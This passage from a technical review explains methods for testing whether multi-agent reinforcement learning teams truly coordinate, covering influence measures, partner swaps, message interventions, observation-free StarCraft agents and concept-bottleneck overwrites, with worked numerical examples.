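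*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of individual actions without using rewards. In its example, two agents must reach a target, and the first can step on a key that unlocks a short route for the second. The second agent will probably take the long way down while the route is locked and the short route to the left once it opens.

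Their method credits the first agent for making the second more certain of what to do. It uses entropy to measure uncertainty, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero's first moves. If the second agent's action probabilities change from 0.8 for down and 0.2 for left to 0.05 for down and 0.95 for left, entropy falls from 0.722 to 0.286 bits, so the first agent gets 0.436 bits of credit. A second version gives credit for making the agents' preferences more alike.

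In many games all the agents move at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore replay each step as if the agents had moved one after another. They measure how each move changes the action probabilities of the agents still to move, then average the results over different move orders and over the whole game.

The method needs policies that choose with some randomness, because a policy that always gives one action probability 1 can't become more certain. It also assumes that every agent sees the whole game and that each agent's move changes only that agent's part of it. When agents move simultaneously, the researchers build the intermediate states from recordings by combining some agents' new positions with other agents' old ones. As with patched activations, these combinations may be unlike anything in the networks' training data.

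In a foraging game, agents that made their teammates more certain about what to do also tended to raise the value function's estimate of the team's prospects. In a game of tag, predators made their prey more certain, probably because it could do little except flee, but lowered its estimated value. The score therefore shows that an action influenced another agent's choice, but not whether the influence helped. It also doesn't show that the first agent meant to help, although the researchers call it the Intended Cooperation Value.

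## Testing coordination by changing partners, messages and observations

When a player in Overcooked picks up an onion that its partner put down, counting the handover can't show whether the player is responding to the partner. To find out, researchers have to change what the partner does, or what the player can perceive, and check whether the player's choices change. These tests help to separate responsive coordination from fixed conventions and from independent play, in which each agent ignores its teammates.

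### Moving one predator like a pendulum

*Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) studies a chase in which three predators pursue one prey in a bounded area. The prey accelerates 33% faster than a predator and has a 25% higher top speed, so a lone predator can rarely catch it. When any predator touches the prey, all three earn the same reward.

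The researchers compared three kinds of predator. Chasers follow a script that always accelerates them straight towards the prey. Springs follow the same script, but simulated springs also link their positions and speeds, so each one's movement affects the others. The third kind learned with MADDPG, a policy-gradient method whose value functions receive every agent's state and actions during training. The prey learned with MADDPG in all three cases.

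After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded ten test episodes for each kind of predator. The learned predators had an average reward of 13.70, compared with 4.29 for the Springs and 1.85 for the Chasers. (Barton and colleagues call these figures log-scaled, but they also describe the learned predators' advantage as roughly tenfold, which fits ordinary numbers better.)

This looks like teamwork. To check, the researchers used convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology. If predator A influences predator B, then B's movements contain traces of A's, and a program can use B's recorded path to estimate where A was:

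1. It combines B's positions at several successive moments into one point, and does this for every moment in the recording.
2. For a given moment, it finds the other moments at which B's recent movements were most similar.
3. It looks up A's positions at those other moments and averages them, giving the closest matches more weight.
4. It compares these estimates with A's actual positions to get a score.
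5. It repeats the process with more and more of the recording.

A longer recording contains closer matches, so if A influences B, the score should rise with more data. This rise is the convergence in the method's name.

However, the predators all chase the same prey, which could produce a high score even if they ignored each other. Barton and colleagues therefore made one predator move like a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) during the test instead of chasing the prey. The other two predators kept their usual policies.

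The pendulum predator strongly influenced the Springs, so the method can detect a real link. Its influence on the Chasers was indistinguishable from zero. The learned predators scored only slightly higher than the Chasers, and the researchers considered the difference too weak for a firm conclusion. The most successful team therefore showed little sign of reacting to its changed member.

Barton and colleagues conclude that high performance doesn't necessarily indicate coordinated behaviour. Their result is evidence against responsive coordination, but the predators could still have followed a fixed convention. For example, each might have learned to approach from a different side, whatever the others were doing.

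In this test, the predators can also influence one another indirectly, through the prey. The prey loses reward when a predator touches it, so it may swerve away from the pendulum predator, and the other predators may then turn to follow the prey. The Chasers react only to the prey, so their near-zero score suggests that this indirect influence had little effect on them, though it could still account for the learned predators' slightly higher score. The researchers could have removed it by making the prey follow a path recorded in an earlier episode.

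Ten episodes are also too few to rule out a weak influence, and the paper doesn't mention repeating the training with other seeds. Each test episode lasted 2,000 steps, compared with 25 in training, so the learned predators may have spent much of the test in unfamiliar situations. They may also respond to a partner that hunts but ignore one that swings about aimlessly. A fairer test would use a partner that still hunts but always approaches from the left.

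### Changing a single action

Researchers can make a much smaller change by replacing one action and letting the game continue. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, do this during training. From one moment in a game, they compare a branch in which an agent takes its actual action with branches in which it takes other available actions. The game state and the teammates' actions are the same in every branch at that step. Afterwards, all the agents follow their policies. The score for the agent's action is

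c = Σₕ wₕ × [1 / (N − 1)] Σⱼ dⱼₕ

where N is the number of agents and dⱼₕ is the average difference between teammate j's situation h steps later in the actual branch and in the alternatives. The weights wₕ add up to 1.

Looking several steps ahead matters because an effect can be delayed. In one example from the paper, a predator gives way to a teammate, which only later reaches a better position for a capture. Influence can also hurt the team. In another example, a predator forces its teammate off course and lowers the team's return. Yu and colleagues therefore reduce the training reward for influence when the team's prospects have worsened.

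They use a learned model to predict the branches, but researchers testing a finished agent could instead save the game and restart it from the same moment. The researchers would need to compare the teammates' choices as well as their positions, because an agent that pushes another into a wall changes the other's future position even if the other never reacts.

### Partners from other training runs

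In cross-play, researchers combine agents from different training runs. Suppose two agents must leave a room by different doors. In five runs, the first agent learns to always go left and the second to always go right, and in another five they learn the opposite. Every original pair succeeds, but of the 90 ways to combine a first agent from one run with a second agent from another, only 40 (44%) succeed. Researchers should report the result for each pairing as well as the average, because the average doesn't show that each combination either always works or always fails.

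A drop in return after swapping partners between training runs doesn't prove that the agents had a fixed convention. They may respond to each other during play, but through a code that only the original pair shares. A small step to the left might mean "I'll take the left door" in one run and the opposite in another, so a mixed pair would misunderstand it.

Steady performance after a change of partner doesn't prove that agents respond to each other. Independent agents should do equally well with any partner of similar skill, and so should agents from runs that all learned the same convention. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where software could supply such a convention. The agents often had several actions with equal estimated values, and one version of the program always chose the first on the list, a move to the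 right. Predators using this rule showed more dependence between their moves than predators that broke ties at random, but they didn't hunt better as a pair. Since every training run could share the rule, changing partners would not necessarily reveal it.

Atif and colleagues also tested partners from other runs, but the obstacles in their game were in different places for each seed, so the new partner had trained on a different map from the one used in the test. If the pair did worse, the cause could be that the two agents hadn't trained together or that the new partner hadn't trained on that map. Training every run on the same maps would separate these explanations.

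### Comparing a pair with its members

Atif and colleagues also measured whether a pair of predators achieved more than its members' separate abilities would explain. They counted captures per step, C, for the trained pair AB, for each trained predator with a partner R that moved at random, and for two random predators. The pair's extra gain is

(C_AB − C_RR) − (C_AR − C_RR) − (C_BR − C_RR)

Suppose two random predators make 0.02 captures per step, and replacing either one with a trained predator raises this to 0.05. If the trained predators' separate contributions add up, two trained predators should make 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.08 captures per step. If they make 0.10, their extra gain is 0.02. The extra gain can also be negative, for example if the predators get in each other's way.

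The experiment had two predators and two prey on grids of 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 squares. The predators and prey learned either separately, with independent Q-learning (IQL), or with central Q-learning, which stores a value for every combination of the two teammates' actions. The researchers also varied the agents' speed and stamina, which gave 24 combinations of methods and conditions on each grid.

On the smaller grid, trained predators were together at a capture more often than random predators in 20 of the 24 combinations, but they were less likely to be on opposite sides of the prey in 21. The pair achieved an extra gain in only two combinations, of 0.009 and 0.023 captures per step. These gains no longer met the researchers' criteria when the agents always chose their best move instead of acting randomly 10% of the time. On the larger grid, no combination showed an extra gain. The researchers'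 explanation that the predators were "ganging up" without coordinating is plausible, because two predators that each chase the nearest prey would often arrive together from the same side.

Central Q-learning predators normally averaged over what their partner might do. Choosing the pair's best joint action instead helped in one setting. With faster prey and unlimited stamina on the small grid, it reduced the time needed for two captures from 40.8 to 23.7 steps and raised the pair's extra gain by 0.035 captures per step. Both predators used the same table of values, so they could choose matching actions without watching each other. An extra gain is therefore evidence that the agents' choices fit together, but it doesn't show that they respond to each other.

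The researchers wrote down their predictions and criteria before measuring coordination on the small grid, so they couldn't select a favourable measure afterwards. However, a single predator could capture prey in this game. Predators might learn to work together more often if every capture required two of them.

### Messages that the receiver ignores

When agents can send messages, a researcher might assume that informative messages explain the team's success. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two properties:

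- **Positive signalling:** an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does.
- **Positive listening:** a message changes how the agent that receives it behaves.

Their experiment shows that agents can have the first property with almost none of the second. Two agents chose actions at the same time, and a payoff table gave their rewards for every combination of actions. Each round used new random payoffs, which both agents saw. Before acting, the agents exchanged messages, each a single symbol with no preset meaning.

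The researchers measured signalling by calculating the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. The table gives the results in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) for games with two, four or eight actions:

| Training set-up | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols replace every message before it arrives | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
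| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, the other agent received random replacements instead of the real messages, so the real messages couldn't have helped the team. They were still about as informative as ordinary messages. The agents' rewards were also nearly the same, at 1.43 with ordinary messages and 1.42 with random replacements in the smallest game.

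The last row helps explain why. An ordinary agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Training made these layers distinguish situations that called for different actions, so the messages also varied with the agent's intended action, even when the message output was untrained. Using separate networks for actions and messages removed most of this relationship.

The receiver had little reason to use the message because it could already see the payoffs. Probes trained to predict the other agent's action were not significantly less accurate without the message.

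### Measuring whether a message changes an action

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues keep the receiver's observation fixed and change only the message. They call the result the causal influence of communication (CIC):

CIC = (1/T) Σ Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

The outer sum runs over T test games. Within each game, p(m) is the probability that the sender chooses message m, p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after that message, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over messages. If the sender chooses two messages equally often, and the receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other, CIC is 0.53 bits. If the receiver ignores the messages, CIC is zero.

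This measure should be calculated within each game and then averaged. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which differ between games, so over many games the receiver may choose each action equally often after every message. A measure calculated on all the games together would then be zero, even though the receiver uses every message.

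The published CIC values have a minimum above zero, so the useful figure is the amount above it. That excess averaged 0.022 in the smallest games, 0.005 in the middle size and 0.000 in the largest. CIC was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3%, 97.9% and 99.9% of games respectively. The receivers therefore ignored the messages in most games, but not all.

CIC can also fail to detect that a receiver is listening. If a sender always chooses the same message in a particular situation, p(m) is 1 for that message and CIC is zero, even if the receiver would act differently after another message. Weighting every possible message equally avoids this, but it includes messages that the receiver may never have encountered.

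Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, found the opposite in a game designed around a private target. Across six runs, the receiver was correct 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled message and 50.0% with no message. Replacing the message while keeping the receiver's situation fixed changed the probability of its action by an average of 0.998. These results are strong evidence that the receiver used the messages in this game, but they don't show that agents generally do so or that the symbols work like human words.

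Removing all messages from a trained team is a less reliable test, because the networks may fail only because they have never received blank messages, even if the usual ones contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one team with a message channel and another without. But Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that a channel adds network capacity, which may help agents learn even if they don't use the channel to communicate. Training a third team whose messages arrive scrambled would control for this, because it would have the same capacity but no way to exchange information.

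### StarCraft teams that can't see the battle

Researchers can also train agents without the observations they would need to respond to one another. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams on the original StarCraft challenge, giving each agent only its own identity and the current time step. They compared these teams with ordinary ones trained using MAPPO and QMIX.

| Result without observations | Maps |
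|---|---|
| MAPPO's win rate was indistinguishable from that of the ordinary team | bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z |
| MAPPO won often, but much less than the ordinary team | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learned nothing useful, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither learned a good policy | corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z |

The codes describe the units in each battle, so 8m_vs_9m has eight marines against nine. The first two rows give examples, while the last lists all the maps where this approach failed completely. The challenge has 14 maps.

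These teams can win by following a memorised timetable of actions because each battle begins with the same units in the same places. The agents can still concentrate their fire on one enemy after another, and their choices may fit together very well, but they are following a fixed convention.

The agents had one other source of information, because the game restricts each agent to its currently available actions. An agent can attack an enemy only when that enemy is in range, so one that always preferred to attack enemy 3, and otherwise moved forward, would react to enemy 3 coming into range without observing it. Some of the apparent timetables may include reactions like this.

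The results show what the game requires, but not how ordinary agents play it. An agent with full observations might learn to watch its teammates even though a fixed timetable of actions would be enough. Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce an ordinary QMIX team's value estimates with all observations and state information hidden. For most of an episode, the typical error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate. The ordinary team could still have used its observations, because the time step and the observations contain much of the same information if every battle develops in nearly the same way.

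Researchers could test the two explanations by holding one unit back for a few steps. Agents following a timetable should still attack at the usual moment, while agents that respond to one another might wait for the delayed unit.

SMACv2 chooses the units and their starting positions at random, which makes memorised action sequences much less useful. The agents without observations failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps, including ones where ordinary MAPPO and QMIX teams often won. Success on these maps is therefore good evidence that agents use information about the current battle, though they may be responding to the enemy and not to their teammates.

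The researchers also created a version in which agents must get some information from teammates. The first agent to see an enemy can keep seeing it, but the enemy stays hidden from the other agents even within their sight range. With six agents against five enemies, teams struggled to get even modest results, although they came close to solving some of the same maps when every agent could see the enemies. The difference shows that the missing information was useful, but it gives no evidence that the agents had learned to pass it on through their movements.

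### Overwriting what an agent represents about its teammate

Hiding a teammate changes the agent's whole observation. A more selective test changes the agent's internal estimate of one fact about that teammate. This is difficult in an ordinary network, so *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) uses concept bottleneck policies. These networks first estimate quantities that people can understand, such as a teammate's position or orientation, and then use the estimates to choose an action. Researchers can overwrite one estimate and leave the rest unchanged.

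In cooperative cooking games, Grupen overwrote agents' concepts and used the resulting drop in performance to distinguish teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently. Overwriting one concept at a time showed that both coordinating agents relied heavily on their estimate of their teammate's orientation.

A large drop is good evidence that an agent uses the estimate, but the agent may not be using it to coordinate. A teammate's orientation could reveal where an object is, just as the opponent's paddle in Pong reveals the position of the ball. The false value may also contradict the agent's other estimates and disrupt the network. As a control, researchers could change a different estimate by a similar amount. Predicting the agent's response would be even more informative. If an agent normally takes whichever door its partner doesn't, changing its estimate to place the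 partner at the right-hand door should make it go left.

If performance doesn't fall, the team may still be coordinating. Agents with a fixed convention don't need to track each other during play, so this test can't distinguish them from independent agents.

Grupen also uses concept bottlenecks to detect lazy agents, which contribute little while their teammates earn the shared reward. Researchers overwrite an agent's estimates about itself, such as its position. If the agent normally does useful work, this should disrupt that work and lower the team's return. If the return barely changes, the team probably wasn't relying on the agent. Researchers could check this by making the agent stand still in a harmless place. This simpler test works with any kind of network, but in both tests an agent that helps mainly by staying out of the way would look lazy.

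In capture the flag, overwriting different estimates revealed that the two red agents had different roles. One did worse only when its estimates of the blue team's attacker or its own flag were wrong, so Grupen identified it as a defender. The other depended on its estimates of both opponents and both flags, which suggested that it was the attacker. These results don't show that either red agent would change roles if its teammate did.

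One agent can also affect another through the game itself. Grupen gives the example of two agents that must each pull the correct lever, one after the other, before the first can choose a door and earn another reward. If someone overwrites the second agent's estimate of the lever's colour, it may pull the wrong lever, and then the first agent never reaches the doors. The first agent's reward therefore depends on the second agent's estimate, even if neither agent observes the other.

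### What each kind of play predicts

The following table gives the results to expect in simple cases:

| Test | Independent play | Fixed convention | Responsive coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the partner's behaviour | The agent's choices stay the same | Its choices stay the same, but no longer fit the partner's | Its choices change to suit the partner |
| Use an equally skilled partner from another run | Return stays about the same | Return falls if the runs learned different conventions | Return holds up unless the agents use different codes |
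| Compare the pair with its members | No extra gain | Extra gain | Extra gain |
| Change a message and keep everything else fixed | The receiver acts as before | The receiver acts as before | The receiver's action changes if the agents coordinate through messages |
| Train new agents that see only identity and time | They can do well if the game is predictable | They can do well if the game is predictable | They can't coordinate this way |
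| Overwrite the agent's estimate of its partner | The agent's choices stay the same | Its choices stay the same | Its choices change to suit the false estimate |

Real teams may rely on fixed conventions in some situations and respond to each other in others. In Overcooked, two agents might always keep to their own halves of the kitchen but respond to each other when passing an onion. Researchers would find the convention if they tested during ordinary cooking and the response if they tested during a handover, so they need to say which situations they tested.

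A change in an agent's choices is also hard to interpret when its partner affects the rest of the game. If the partner blocks a corridor, an agent may take another route because it has seen the partner or because it can't move forward. Making the partner invisible while it still blocks the corridor can distinguish these explanations. An agent that changes its route only after running into the obstacle wasn't anticipating its partner's movements.

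An agent may fail to respond to a change because the change is irrelevant or too strange. Barton and colleagues' pendulum predator is too strange. Testing several realistic changes that should each call for a different response would give a clearer answer.

An agent may respond to its partner without coordinating, because the response may not help the team. Researchers can test whether it helps by changing the partner's behaviour and restarting the game from the same moment under two conditions. The agent responds freely in one and repeats the actions it would have taken with its original partner in the other. The response helps if the team's average return is higher when the agent responds freely.
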